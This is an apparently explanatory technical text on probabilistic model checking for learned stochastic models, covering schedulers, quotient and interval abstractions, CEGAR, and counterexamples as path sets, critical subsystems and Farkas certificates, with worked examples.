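# Probabilistic counterexamples and abstraction refinement for stochastic learned models

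## Probability thresholds, abstraction and learned stochastic models

Probabilistic model checking is a branch of formal verification, which proves properties of a system rather than testing samples of its behaviour. A model checker takes a mathematical model whose steps are partly random and a requirement such as "the probability of a collision is at most 0.1", and computes whether the model meets the requirement. Applications range from randomized distributed algorithms and security protocols to biological systems. If the model fails, engineers want a counterexample, a piece of the model's behaviour that accounts for the failure. If the model is too large to check, they replace it with an abstraction, a smaller model that groups many states together, and refine the abstraction wherever it is too crude.

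Many stochastic models are now learned from data. A neural network trained on the recorded behaviour of a robot or a vehicle takes the current situation and an action, and returns a probability distribution over the next situation. A model checker has no list of states to work through in such a network, and sometimes cannot read the probabilities from it directly. Most of the theory, which was developed for hand-written models, still applies to learned ones, but there are more ways for a correct calculation to lead to a wrong conclusion.

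### Markov chains, decision processes and schedulers

A Markov chain is a set of states, each with one probability distribution over next states. A run starts in an initial state and draws each next state using only the current state's distribution. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues explain in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that the probability of a finite path is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end at their first visit to a bad state.

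A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice to a Markov chain. Each state offers one or more actions, and the action determines the distribution over next states. The choice may represent a controller's decision, or something the modeller doesn't know and doesn't want to assign probabilities to. Because the choices have no probabilities, an MDP by itself has no single probability of reaching a bad state. A scheduler is a rule that picks an action in every state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain with a single probability of reaching a bad state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, list "policy" and "strategy" as other names for a scheduler, and some papers use "adversary".

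A five-state MDP illustrates most of what can go wrong. It comes from an example in *On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems*, a survey by Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues, but omits one action, so its values differ from those in the survey.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | s1 (0.5), s2 (0.5) |
| s1 | a | t (0.5), F (0.5) |
| s2 | b | t (0.8), F (0.2) |
| t | b | F (0.8), t (0.2) |
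| t | c | t (1) |

F is the bad state, and a run that enters F stays there. Only t offers a real choice. Two paths reach F without passing through t, one through s1 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and one through s2 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. No scheduler can prevent either, so the probability of reaching F is at least 0.35. The run reaches t with the remaining probability, 0.65. If the scheduler always picks c there, the run never enters F, and the total stays at 0.35. If it always picks b, the run avoids F only if the 0.2 branch is taken every time, which has probability zero, so the total is 1. Schedulers with memory can give totals in between. Picking b once and c from then on gives 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.87.

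For larger models a checker solves equations. Write $x_s$ for the maximum probability of reaching F from state $s$. Then $x_F = 1$, and for every other state

$$x_s = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}$$

with a minimum in place of the maximum for the smallest probability. Value iteration starts with zero everywhere except in F and applies the equation again and again. In t the maximum climbs through 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992 towards 1, while the minimum never leaves 0. Starting from zero is important, because for action c the equation reads $x_t = x_t$, which every number satisfies; the right answer is the least solution.

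### Threshold properties

A threshold property requires that the probability of reaching a bad state be at most p. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, give "at most 3%" as a typical case. For an MDP the bound must hold under every scheduler, so the checker compares the maximum probability with p. There are infinitely many schedulers, but those that always choose the same action in a given state attain both the maximum and the minimum, and a finite MDP has finitely many of them (two in the example).

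A counterexample to a probability threshold may need several paths, whereas one path to a bad state is enough in ordinary verification, which asks only whether that state is reachable. If p = 0.3 in the example and the scheduler always chooses c in t, the model violates the property because the total probability of reaching F is 0.35, but each of the two paths to F has a probability below 0.3. The counterexample must therefore include both paths. In a model with loops, it may need a great many.

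### What a learned model provides

The concrete model is the model under study, which an abstraction simplifies. Here it is a trained network, and such networks come with two interfaces.

One kind of learned stochastic model returns the parameters of a distribution. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the traditional design, in which two small networks compute the mean and the diagonal covariance matrix of a Gaussian from a state and an action. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded transitions. Because the covariance is diagonal, the coordinates of the next state are independent. The probability of landing in a box-shaped region is therefore a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities, which a checker can calculate for any starting state.

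The other kind is a sampler, which returns one next state per call. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) writes it as $s' = f(s, a, \varepsilon)$, where $f$ is a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into an output by removing noise in steps) and $\varepsilon$ is the fresh noise for that call. The probability of landing in a region is the probability of drawing an $\varepsilon$ that $f$ maps into it, and nobody has a formula for that set of noise values. A checker that treats the sampler as a black box can only estimate the probability by calling it many times and counting how often the next state falls in the region. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists the lack of transition structure as a drawback of diffusion-based dynamics because it complicates their use in decision-making.

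With either interface, the model is the entire distribution. People often run a learned model forward by feeding its average prediction back in as the next input. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) points out that this does not produce a sample from the model. On a simple autoregressive process, in which each value is a multiple of the last plus noise, the squared error of the average forecast grows from 0.998 to 5.10 over sixteen steps. This method cannot check a threshold property, because the averaged run is a single trajectory that either enters the bad region or doesn't, so it suggests a probability of 0 or 1 when the true probability may be 0.35.

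The states of such a model are usually vectors of real numbers, so there are infinitely many. The model is a Markov chain if it includes the agent's policy, and an MDP if the guarantee should cover any action the agent might take. Value iteration cannot enumerate the states in either case.

### Blocks and the quotient MDP

The standard solution is to divide the state space into finitely many blocks, also called cells. The blocks can come from a grid or from a list of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of each state, such as "the speed is above 10". States that satisfy the same predicates go into the same block, so n predicates produce at most 2ⁿ blocks. No block may contain both bad and harmless states.

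In *Reachability Analysis of Probabilistic Systems by Successive Refinements*, D’Argenio, Jeannet and colleagues (2001) build a smaller MDP, the quotient, whose states are the blocks. For every concrete state in a block and every action available there, the block receives an action with a "lifted" distribution, which assigns to each block the total probability of the next states it contains.

The states in the example can be grouped into the blocks {s0}, {s1, s2}, {t} and {F}. From {s0}, action a now leads to {s1, s2} with probability 1. In {s1, s2}, action a, inherited from s1, leads to t or F with probability 0.5 each, and action b, inherited from s2, leads to t with probability 0.8 and to F with probability 0.2. Nothing changes in t. A scheduler minimizes the probability of reaching F by picking b in {s1, s2} and c in t, which gives 0.2. It maximizes the probability by picking b in t every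 time, which gives 1. The quotient's range is therefore 0.2 to 1, which contains the true range of 0.35 to 1.

The quotient theorem says that this always happens. For a concrete model $M$ and a partition $Q$ into blocks,

$$P^{\min}_{M/Q}(F) \;\le\; P^{\min}_{M}(F) \;\le\; P^{\max}_{M}(F) \;\le\; P^{\max}_{M/Q}(F).$$

D'Argenio and colleagues prove this using probabilistic simulation, a relation under which one model can match every step of another. Given any scheduler of the concrete model, a quotient scheduler can remember the blocks visited so far and pick the lifted distributions as often as the concrete runs use them. It then produces the same random sequence of blocks as the concrete runs, so some quotient scheduler can achieve whatever a concrete scheduler can. In the example, half of the concrete runs are in s1 and half in s2, so the quotient scheduler picks a and b with probability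 0.5 each in {s1, s2}. If it also picks c in t, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35, the true minimum.

The reverse fails because a quotient scheduler may also pick b in {s1, s2} every time, which no concrete scheduler can match, since a run in s1 must take a. If the quotient's maximum is at most p, so is the concrete maximum, and a "safe" result carries over. An "unsafe" result may not, because the extra choices can raise the quotient's maximum above p even when the concrete maximum is at most p.

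The abstraction can raise a false alarm if action b is removed from t, so that a run reaching t stays there without reaching F. The reduced example has no choices left, and its probability of reaching F is exactly 0.35. The quotient still has its choice in {s1, s2}, so its probability can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. For p = 0.6, this range proves the model safe. For p = 0.4, the quotient's maximum of 0.5 exceeds the threshold, which is a false alarm because the model itself meets it.

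The gap can be far wider. D'Argenio and colleagues describe a counter that starts at 0 and at each step either goes up by one or halts, with probability 0.5 each, until it reaches 20. It halts at 15 or above with probability 31/2²⁰, about 0.00003. If the values 1 to 14 form one block and 15 to 19 another, the quotient gives a range of 0 to 0.25 for this probability. The upper end comes from a scheduler that behaves as if the counter stood at 14 as soon as it enters the first block, skipping thirteen random steps. Against a threshold of 0.01 this looks like a clear violation, although the true probability is more than 300 times smaller than the threshold.

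An "unsafe" verdict on the quotient carries over to the concrete model if the quotient's minimum probability exceeds p, because every concrete scheduler then exceeds p too. In the example, the minimum is 0.2, so the concrete model is unsafe for p = 0.1. Dehnert and colleagues' statement that only positive results carry over from a quotient refers to the usual check, which uses only the maximum. The result is inconclusive when p falls between the quotient's minimum and maximum.

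### Interval MDPs

In the quotient of a learned model with continuous states, a block contains infinitely many states, each with its own distribution, so it would need infinitely many actions. An interval MDP (IMDP) avoids this by keeping only a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. It represents all MDPs whose probabilities lie within the bounds. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for systems known only from data. For each action and target block, the interval between the bounds must contain the probability of moving to that block from every state in the source block.

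In the example, s1 and s2 have one action each, so we can drop the action names. The merged block then moves to t with a probability in [0.5, 0.8] and to F with a probability in [0.2, 0.5]. In the literature, an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks the worst admissible probabilities. Suilen and colleagues give a procedure for finding them. It first assigns every successor its lower bound, for a total of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 here. It then adds the remaining 0.3 to the most dangerous successor until that successor reaches its upper bound, and passes any remainder to the next. In the reduced example, all 0.3 goes to F, which ends at 0.5, the same worst case as in the quotient.

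With three or more successors, intervals can be looser than the quotient because they may admit combinations of probabilities that no state in the block or mixture of those states has. The probabilities may also take different values within their intervals at each visit, which is reasonable for a block because a run can enter it at a different concrete state each time.

### The refinement loop

An inconclusive result calls for a better partition, and splitting every block would soon bring back the size problem. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which dates from 2000 and began with non-random systems, uses the failed check to decide where to split:

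1. Build a coarse abstraction and check the property on it. If the property holds there, stop: the concrete model is safe.
2. If it fails, extract a counterexample from the abstraction.
3. Test whether the concrete model can reproduce the counterexample. If it can, the counterexample is realizable and the concrete model is unsafe.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious. Find out which block made it possible, split that block, and go back to the first step.

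In the reduced example with p = 0.4, the counterexample is the quotient scheduler that picks action a in the block {s1, s2}. This choice is impossible in s2 of the concrete model, where a is unavailable. Splitting the block into {s1} and {s2} restores the exact value of 0.35, and the next check succeeds.

Probability complicates the third step. In a system without randomness, the counterexample is one path, and the test is whether some concrete path matches it. In a probabilistic system, as Hermanns and colleagues explain, the abstract counterexample is a Markov chain, generally with cycles, and the test must determine how much of its probability corresponds to concrete paths. On a finite model, the loop must end if each round splits at least one block, because eventually every state would have its own block. On an infinite model, as nearly all learned models are, it may run forever.

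### Three errors that a verdict can hide

Suppose a tool reports that the probability of reaching F is above 0.4. For a learned model, the report can be wrong for three unrelated reasons, each with its own fix.

The tool may have grouped states that behave differently. In the reduced example, this is the only source of error. Every number in the quotient is exact, yet the computed maximum is 0.5 when the true value is 0.35. A sound abstraction can only overestimate the maximum, so the error causes false alarms but never a false "safe". Refining the abstraction removes the error, but adding more data does not.

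The tool may instead have estimated probabilities from too few samples. Suppose the model is a sampler, and the checker calls it 100 times from s1 and 100 times from s2, then averages the two frequencies of F. If the true average is 0.35, the estimate will still exceed 0.4 about one time in twenty by chance. Sampling error can also make the estimate too low and hide a real violation. Statistical methods therefore report a range with a confidence level, which is the probability, over the random draw of samples, that the stated bound holds. More calls shrink the range. Splitting blocks tends to widen it when the number of samples is fixed, because there are more probabilities to estimate and fewer samples for each. Nazeri and colleagues handle both errors. They use known Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the system's response changes from one state to the next, to cover every state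 in a block, and confidence bounds to account for the finite data.

The third possibility is that the calculation is correct for the learned model, but the model doesn't match the real system. Suppose the real system goes from s2 to F with probability 0.4, while the network gives 0.2. The real probability in the reduced example is then 0.45, which is above the threshold, but an error-free check of the network returns 0.35 and "safe". Because the error is in the network, only observations of the real system can reveal it, not finer blocks or further calls to the network.

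Networks are most likely to be wrong where they had no training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) reports that the predicted variance is arbitrary at unfamiliar states, and that in practice it sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity. Collapse is the dangerous case for verification because the model then assigns all probability to one outcome and none to a bad state nearby. Keeping the variance within the range seen in training helped considerably, but this only ensures that the variance is plausible, and it may still be wrong.

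The size of the third error is usually unknown. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) distinguish indirect methods, which first learn a model and then analyse it, from direct methods, which draw conclusions from the recorded data without a model. They write that the mismatch between model and system in indirect methods "remains difficult to quantify". Direct methods avoid this mismatch but need assumptions of their own. The guarantee of Nazeri and colleagues holds for the real system only if the Lipschitz constants are valid, the noise in different coordinates is independent and the samples are drawn independently.

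Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but forklifts use the shortcut and the training data contain none of them. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected data there, which requires a running estimate of the model's error in each region. The paper is a research agenda, and it describes current estimators of that error as conservative and often static, built for fixed data or for state spaces the agent has already fully explored.

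## Counterexamples as sets of paths and as critical subsystems

When a model violates a property that limits the probability of reaching a bad state to p, the model checker returns only the actual probability, such as 0.92 where p is 0.4. Identifying the behaviour responsible takes a further computation after the check, and Ábrahám and colleagues knew of no algorithm that produces a probabilistic counterexample during the check itself. The counterexample is either a set of paths to bad states whose probabilities add up to more than p, or a critical subsystem, which is a part of the model where the probability of reaching a bad state already exceeds p.

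Both forms need a finite model. In a network that returns a Gaussian over real-valued states, every individual path has probability zero, so the probabilities of any list of paths sum to zero. Counterexamples for learned models therefore use paths through the blocks of an abstraction, and such a counterexample directly shows only that the abstraction violates the property.

The following Markov chain, an example from Ábrahám and colleagues with its states renamed, has loops, which is where the two forms differ most.

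| State | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|
| A (start) | B (0.5), C (0.25), X (0.25) |
| B | C (0.5), F (0.5) |
| C | B (0.5), D (0.5) |
| D | B (0.7), F (0.3) |
| X | Y (1) |
| Y | F (0.5), Z (0.5) |
| Z | X (0.25), Y (0.25), E (0.5) |

F is the bad state and E is a harmless end state, and a run that enters either one stays there. A run eventually reaches F with probability 1 from B, C or D, and with probability 2/3 from X. The total probability of reaching F is 0.75 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 11/12, or about 0.92.

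### Searching for the most probable paths

Han, Katoen and Damman, in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, look for a smallest counterexample, meaning one with as few paths as possible and, among sets of that size, the highest total probability. They treat the chain as a road map and give each transition the length

$$w(s,s') = -\log P(s,s').$$

The length of a transition is defined as minus the logarithm of its probability, so a transition with probability 1 has length 0 and less probable transitions are longer. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the length of a path is minus the logarithm of the path's probability. The most probable path to F is therefore the shortest, and a standard shortest-path algorithm such as Dijkstra's will find it.

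For p = 0.4 in the example, the shortest path is A–B–F, with length 1.39 and probability 0.25. The next is A–X–Y–F, with length 2.08 and probability 0.125. A–C–B–F and A–B–C–B–F tie for third, each with probability 0.0625. The first two paths total 0.375, and adding either of the tied paths gives 0.4375, so a smallest counterexample has three paths. Taking the most probable paths first gives a smallest counterexample because replacing a path in a set with a more probable one raises the total without making the set larger.

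The number of paths needed isn't known beforehand, so Han and colleagues use algorithms that list the shortest paths one by one and can stop after any of them. The running time grows with the number of paths, k, which can be exponential in the size of the chain.

Often the property only concerns a fixed horizon, such as the first 50 steps, and Dijkstra's algorithm may return a path longer than that. Han and colleagues instead use a version of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which builds up paths by their number of steps, and extend it to list the next most probable paths within the horizon. They also cover requirements such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9". This requirement fails when runs that never reach the goal have a total probability above 0.1, so they search for paths to states from which the goal is unreachable.

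### Why a finite set is enough for "at most p"

A chain with loops can have infinitely many paths to F, but if the property "at most p" fails, finitely many of them are enough to refute it. The probabilities of all these paths sum to some number L greater than p. Adding them one at a time produces running totals that come arbitrarily close to L, so at some point the total exceeds p. The paths added so far are then a counterexample.

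This argument requires L to exceed p, but "less than p" also fails when L equals p. For example, a state that moves to F with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is reaches F with probability 1, which violates "less than 1". The first n paths have total probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is below 1 for every n, so only the infinite set of all these paths is a counterexample.

### The cost of loops

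A finite set may still contain very many paths. Suppose a crude model of a robot has a state that fails, through a collision, with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise stays put. There is one path for each step at which the first failure can occur, and the first k paths have a total probability of 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Exceeding a threshold of 0.5 therefore takes 69 paths, and exceeding 0.999 takes 688. An engineer learns nothing from reading the later paths, because they differ only in how many steps the robot takes before it collides.

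Han and colleagues found the same growth in a leader election protocol. N processes in a ring each pick a random number from 1 to K, and the process with the highest unique number becomes the leader. If no number is unique, they start another round. With N = 4 and K = 8, there are 4,096 possible combinations of picks, and 3,920 of them elect a leader in the first round, for a probability of about 0.957. To exceed 0.99, the counterexample must include paths from the second round, each of which combines one of the 176 failed combinations with a successful one. By the formula Han and colleagues derive for the number of paths per round, the counterexample needs about 557,000 paths in total.

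Their remedy is to describe many paths with one regular expression, the notation that programmers use for text patterns. In it, a star means "repeat any number of times". The value of an expression is the total probability of the paths it describes, and three rules determine it: parts in sequence multiply, alternatives add, and

$$\mathrm{val}(r^*) = \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{val}(r)} \quad \text{if } \mathrm{val}(r) < 1.$$

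For the robot, the expression "stay, any number of times, then fail" has the value 1/(1 − 0.99) × 0.01 = 1, so it can replace the full list of paths. Expressions like this also work for the bound "less than p", where a counterexample may need infinitely many paths, because the star ("any number of times") covers them all.

To build the expressions, the algorithm finds the most probable path, removes the states along it one by one, and labels the new direct connections with expressions for the detours they replace. It stops when the total exceeds p. The order of removal affects the length of the result, and no efficient algorithm can even approximate the shortest expression, so Han and colleagues use a heuristic order. With a fixed horizon, the rules overcount because a star also includes paths longer than the horizon. The algorithm must then calculate a separate value for each path length,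 which takes a lot of computation.

For the leader election, the expression has Kᴺ + 4 symbols, which is 4,100 in the case above. Most of them list the individual picks. If the checker first merges states that behave identically, the length falls to 6 for every N and K, and the expression consists of the start, any number of failed rounds, a successful round and the leader. In a second case study, on the Crowds protocol for anonymous web browsing, the bad outcome is that a dishonest member observes the sender twice. The most probable path to this outcome has a probability of 1/9. The whole expression evaluates to 0.274, matching the model checker's result, and describes two dishonest observations with any number of honest relays before each.

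Another way to shorten the list is to group states by strongly connected component, a set of states in which each can reach all the others. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a method by Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum that replaces each component with direct transitions from its entrances to its exits, with probabilities computed by a model checker. In the example, the components are {B, C, D} and {X, Y, Z}. After the replacement, B and C lead to F with probability 1, and X leads to F with probability 2/3 and to E with probability 1/3. Only three paths to F remain, and one of them, A–B–F, now has probability 0.5, which refutes "at most 0.4" by itself. The method doesn't work for properties with a fixed horizon, because it discards the number of steps taken inside a component.

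### When the scheduler is part of the counterexample

In an MDP, a path set refutes a threshold property only if one scheduler can produce all its paths. Suppose that in state u, action a leads to v and action b leads to w. From v, the run enters F with probability 0.5, returns to u with 0.4 and ends harmlessly with 0.1. From w, it enters F with probability 0.4, returns to u with 0.5 and ends harmlessly with 0.1. The two most probable paths to F are u–v–F (0.5) and u–w–F (0.4). Their probabilities sum to 0.9, but the highest probability of reaching F under any scheduler is 5/6, obtained by always choosing a. No scheduler attains the sum because the first path requires a at the first visit to u and the second requires b.

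The simple solution is to take a maximizing scheduler from the model checker and search the Markov chain it induces, but this requires holding the whole MDP in memory. Aljazzar and Leue's method, which Ábrahám and colleagues explain on this MDP, instead generates paths while exploring the model, stores them in a tree that records the choices each path requires, and adds up the probabilities of compatible paths only. For p = 0.75, the search stops after eight paths, when three of them fit one scheduler and total 0.5 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.76. That scheduler is history-dependent because it picks a, then b, then a on successive visits to u, although always choosing a would also violate the property.

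### Critical subsystems

A critical subsystem is a counterexample made of states instead of paths. It keeps some of the model's states, including the initial one, and the transitions between them with their original probabilities. Transitions to removed states now lead to a sink from which F cannot be reached. Removing states therefore cannot raise the probability of reaching F, so if this probability exceeds p in the subsystem, it also exceeds p in the full model. The robot's subsystem consists of the working state and F, and it refutes every threshold below 1.

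In the nine-state chain, {A, B, C, F} is critical for p = 0.4. Within this subsystem, the probability of reaching F is 2/3 from B and 1/3 from C, so A reaches F with probability 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 5/12, or about 0.417. The subsystem includes every path that goes back and forth between B and C, however often.

One way to find a smallest critical subsystem is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ábrahám and colleagues give each state $s$ a variable $x_s$, which is 1 if the subsystem keeps the state and 0 otherwise, and a variable $q_s$ between 0 and 1 for the probability of reaching F from $s$ inside the subsystem. After removing states such as E that can't reach F, a solver minimizes

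$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_{A} + \sum_s x_s$$

subject to

$$q_F = x_F, \qquad q_s \le x_s, \qquad q_s \le \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,q_{s'} \ \ (s \ne F), \qquad q_A > p.$$

The constraint $q_s \le x_s$ forces the probability to zero in every removed state. The next constraint limits each state's probability to what its successors supply, and the last makes the subsystem critical. The sum in the objective counts the states. The term with −½ favours the more probable of two subsystems of equal size, but it is too small to offset the addition of a state.

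For an MDP, the program must choose the scheduler and the subsystem together, because the scheduler with the highest probability of reaching F may not have the smallest critical subsystem. The program also needs constraints that require a path out of every state where the scheduler could avoid F forever. Without them, if u had a third action that stayed in u, the constraint for that action would be $q_u \le q_u$. The solver could then set $q_u = 1$ and return u alone as a critical subsystem, although a run that never leaves u never reaches F.

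Heuristic searches are faster but don't guarantee a minimal subsystem. They start from the most probable path and add states until the subsystem is critical. A global search adds the states of the next most probable path from the initial state to F. In the example, it ends with the six states A, B, C, X, Y and F and a probability of 13/24. A local search looks for the most probable detour that leaves the current subsystem and returns to it. After A–B–F, it finds B–C–B, adds C, and stops at the four-state optimum.

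### How hard the smallest subsystem is to find

The time needed to find a smallest path set grows with the number of paths, whereas the difficulty with subsystems is choosing the states. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) prove in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a Markov chain has a subsystem with at most k states that reaches the target with at least a given threshold probability. A proposed subsystem can therefore be checked in polynomial time, but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. Earlier work had proved NP-completeness for MDPs and conjectured it for Markov chains.

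The result holds even for chains without loops. The proof encodes the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all connected to each other. The chain has one state for each point and one for each connection, with transitions from every point to its connections. A small subsystem passes the threshold only if the points it keeps form a clique. Funke and colleagues have a polynomial algorithm only for chains that are trees apart from the final good and bad states. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves and stores, for every state and every size, the highest probability that a subsystem of that size can achieve.

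### Farkas certificates

A critical subsystem is good evidence for a person, but checking it means solving another reachability problem, in principle as hard as the original. A certificate should be easier to check than to find. Funke and colleagues obtain such certificates from Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, a related system has one. They assume that under every scheduler a run eventually ends in a good or a bad final state. Idle loops, such as action c in state t of the previous section's MDP, must therefore be collapsed in a preprocessing step.

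Two of the certificates assign a number $z_s$ to every non-final state. To prove that the MDP is safe, meaning that no scheduler exceeds p, it is enough to find numbers with

$$z_s \ge P(s,a,F) + \sum_{t} P(s,a,t)\,z_t \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } a, \qquad z_{s_0} \le p,$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state and $t$ runs over the non-final states. Numbers that satisfy the first condition are upper bounds on the maximum probability. Turning both inequality signs round, with > p at the end, gives lower bounds on the minimum probability and proves that every scheduler exceeds p. In the MDP with states u, v and w, setting all three numbers to 0.8 proves this for p = 0.75. The inequalities require 0.8 to be at most 0.8 for u under either action, at most 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82 for v, and at most 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 for w.

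The usual counterexample claims only that some scheduler exceeds p. Its certificate assigns a number $y_{s,a} \ge 0$ to every pair of state and action, such that

$$\sum_a y_{t,a} - \sum_{s,a} y_{s,a}\,P(s,a,t) \le \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t = s_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s,a} y_{s,a}\,P(s,a,F) > p.$$

One can think of $y_{s,a}$ as the average number of times a run takes action a in state s. The first condition says that a run can't leave a state more often than it arrives there, counting the start as one arrival. The second adds up the probability that flows into F. If the scheduler always picks a in u, a run visits u and v an average of 5/3 times each, and the flow into F is 5/3 × 0.5 = 5/6.

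The non-zero entries of a certificate identify a subsystem. Here only the entries for (u, a) and for v are non-zero, so w is not needed, and u, v and F form a critical subsystem. In the nine-state chain, the values 5/12, 2/3 and 1/3 for A, B and C, with zeros elsewhere, satisfy the lower-bound inequalities and identify the subsystem found earlier. For thresholds of the form "at least λ", Funke and colleagues prove that a set of states or state-action pairs gives a witnessing subsystem exactly when some non-negative certificate is zero outside the set. The result extends to "more than p" by taking λ to be the value that the certificate proves. Finding a smallest subsystem therefore means finding a certificate with as many zeros as possible.

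This leads to a heuristic that avoids integer variables. A solver first finds the certificate whose entries have the smallest sum. It then solves the problem again, weighting each nonzero entry by the reciprocal of its previous value, so that small entries are penalized more and tend to drop to zero. Entries that are already zero get a very high weight. In tests on the Crowds protocol, the first reweighting made the subsystems noticeably smaller, and further rounds changed little.

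A certificate protects against bugs in the model checker, which are separate from the three errors in the previous section. Rounding can still cause errors. When Funke and colleagues recomputed their subsystems' probabilities with the model checker PRISM, the results differed in fewer than 0.5% of the instances, always by less than 10⁻⁸. They attribute the differences to floating-point arithmetic in both programs.

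### What the tools can handle

COMICS implements the global and local searches. It can also work on a chain with collapsed components and expand the ones the user wants to inspect. Ábrahám and colleagues, most of whom helped build COMICS, compare it with DiPro, an older tool that explores the model only as far as its search requires. On chains of up to about a million states, COMICS was faster and returned smaller subsystems. DiPro can be the better choice for larger chains. Algorithms that store the chain as a decision diagram, which compresses its states and transitions, produced counterexamples for chains with billions of states, on which the other methods failed.

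A third program, LTLSubsys, solves the mixed-integer problem exactly and is almost always slower than the heuristic tools. In some cases the local search came within about 10% of the optimum in considerably less time. The exact solver often finds the smallest subsystem within seconds and spends the rest of its time proving that nothing smaller exists, so a user who doesn't need that proof can stop it early.

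Funke and colleagues tested their certificate heuristic against COMICS with limits of 30 minutes and 100 GB of memory. One model, with 15,875 states, describes a protocol that sends a file in 512 pieces and retransmits lost ones. On this model, COMICS's local search reported an error at thresholds of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and above, and its global search ran out of memory at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The heuristic stayed below 200 MB, and its running time didn't depend on the threshold, while COMICS slowed as the threshold rose. The exact programs timed out on almost every instance. The heuristic has two versions, one for each kind of certificate, and each did better on one of the two Markov chain benchmarks. Funke and colleagues couldn't yet predict which would do better on a given chain, and two protocols are little evidence for a general ranking.

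### Counterexamples made of program commands

Engineers rarely write a Markov model state by state. In PRISM's language, a model is a program of guarded commands, each consisting of a condition and the random updates that follow when it holds. A subsystem with thousands of states may come from a handful of these commands, which are the part an engineer can correct. The mixed-integer program extends to commands with one 0–1 variable for each. If the scheduler uses a transition, its constraints require selecting every command that helped generate that transition, and the solver minimizes the number of selected commands. This minimization is also NP-hard.

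Ábrahám and colleagues give an example with six commands. One flips a coin, two run together to process data, two run together to undo a flip that came up tails, and one lets the program idle after processing. The program reaches the bad state when it has processed data and the coin shows heads. For p = 0.4, the flip and the two processing commands form a smallest counterexample. For p = 0.9, the counterexample also needs the two undo commands, because the scheduler has to repeat the flip until it comes up heads. A neural transition model has no commands to select from, so this kind of counterexample is available only for program code around the network, such as a hand-written controller.

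### Paths or subsystems in a refinement loop

In a CEGAR loop, paths make it easier to test whether a counterexample is realizable. The checker can test them one at a time, and a path that fails in the concrete model shows the block where it failed. The probabilistic CEGAR method of Hermanns and colleagues uses path sets for this reason. Ábrahám and colleagues also mention the use of tree-shaped counterexamples to refine abstractions when a verifier checks a system one component at a time.

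Sets of paths again handle loops poorly. If the robot's working state is a block of concrete states, a threshold of 0.5 produces 69 abstract paths, and the checker has to test runs of up to 69 steps that all pass through the same block. The critical subsystem replaces these paths with two blocks, which makes it clear that the working block is the only candidate for a split. But the subsystem is harder to test, because the checker must determine the probability of reaching F over all concrete runs that stay within the two blocks. If the blocks contain infinitely many states, this is the kind of problem the abstraction was meant to avoid.

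A certificate that every scheduler reaches F with probability above p needs no such test, because the quotient theorem implies that the same is true of the concrete model. The corresponding subsystem must keep every action of the states it retains, since deleting an action that rarely leads to F could raise the minimum probability. According to Funke and colleagues, nobody had considered subsystems for the minimum probability before their work.

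## Probabilistic CEGAR: how much of an abstract counterexample is real

When a check on the abstraction fails, the refinement loop has to work out how much of the counterexample's probability the concrete model can reproduce. In 2008, Hermanns and colleagues published a method that breaks the counterexample into paths and tests each one with a logic solver. They implemented it in the tool PASS and knew of no earlier work that combined counterexample-guided refinement with predicates for probabilistic systems. A later survey by Dehnert and colleagues still presented the loop with path sets because it was unclear how to use more compact counterexamples, such as critical subsystems, for this purpose.

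### Models written as programs

PASS doesn't list the concrete states. Its input is a program of guarded commands, in a language based on PRISM's but with variables that can take infinitely many values. The five-state MDP of the running example can also be written this way, by slightly changing a program from Dehnert and colleagues' survey:

| Command | Guard | Updates (probability) |
|---|---|---|
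| a | x + y ≤ 1 | x′ = x + 1 (0.5), or x′ = x + 1 and y′ = y + 1 (0.5) |
| b | x + y = 2 | x′ = 2 and y′ = x − 1 (0.8), or x′ = 2 (0.2) |
| c | x = 2 | no change (1) |

A state is a pair (x, y). The initial state s0 is (0, 0), s1 is (1, 0), s2 is (1, 1), t is (2, 0) and the bad state F is (2, 1). A command is available wherever its guard holds, and a primed variable is the variable's value after the step. In s1, for example, command a leads to t or F with probability 0.5 each.

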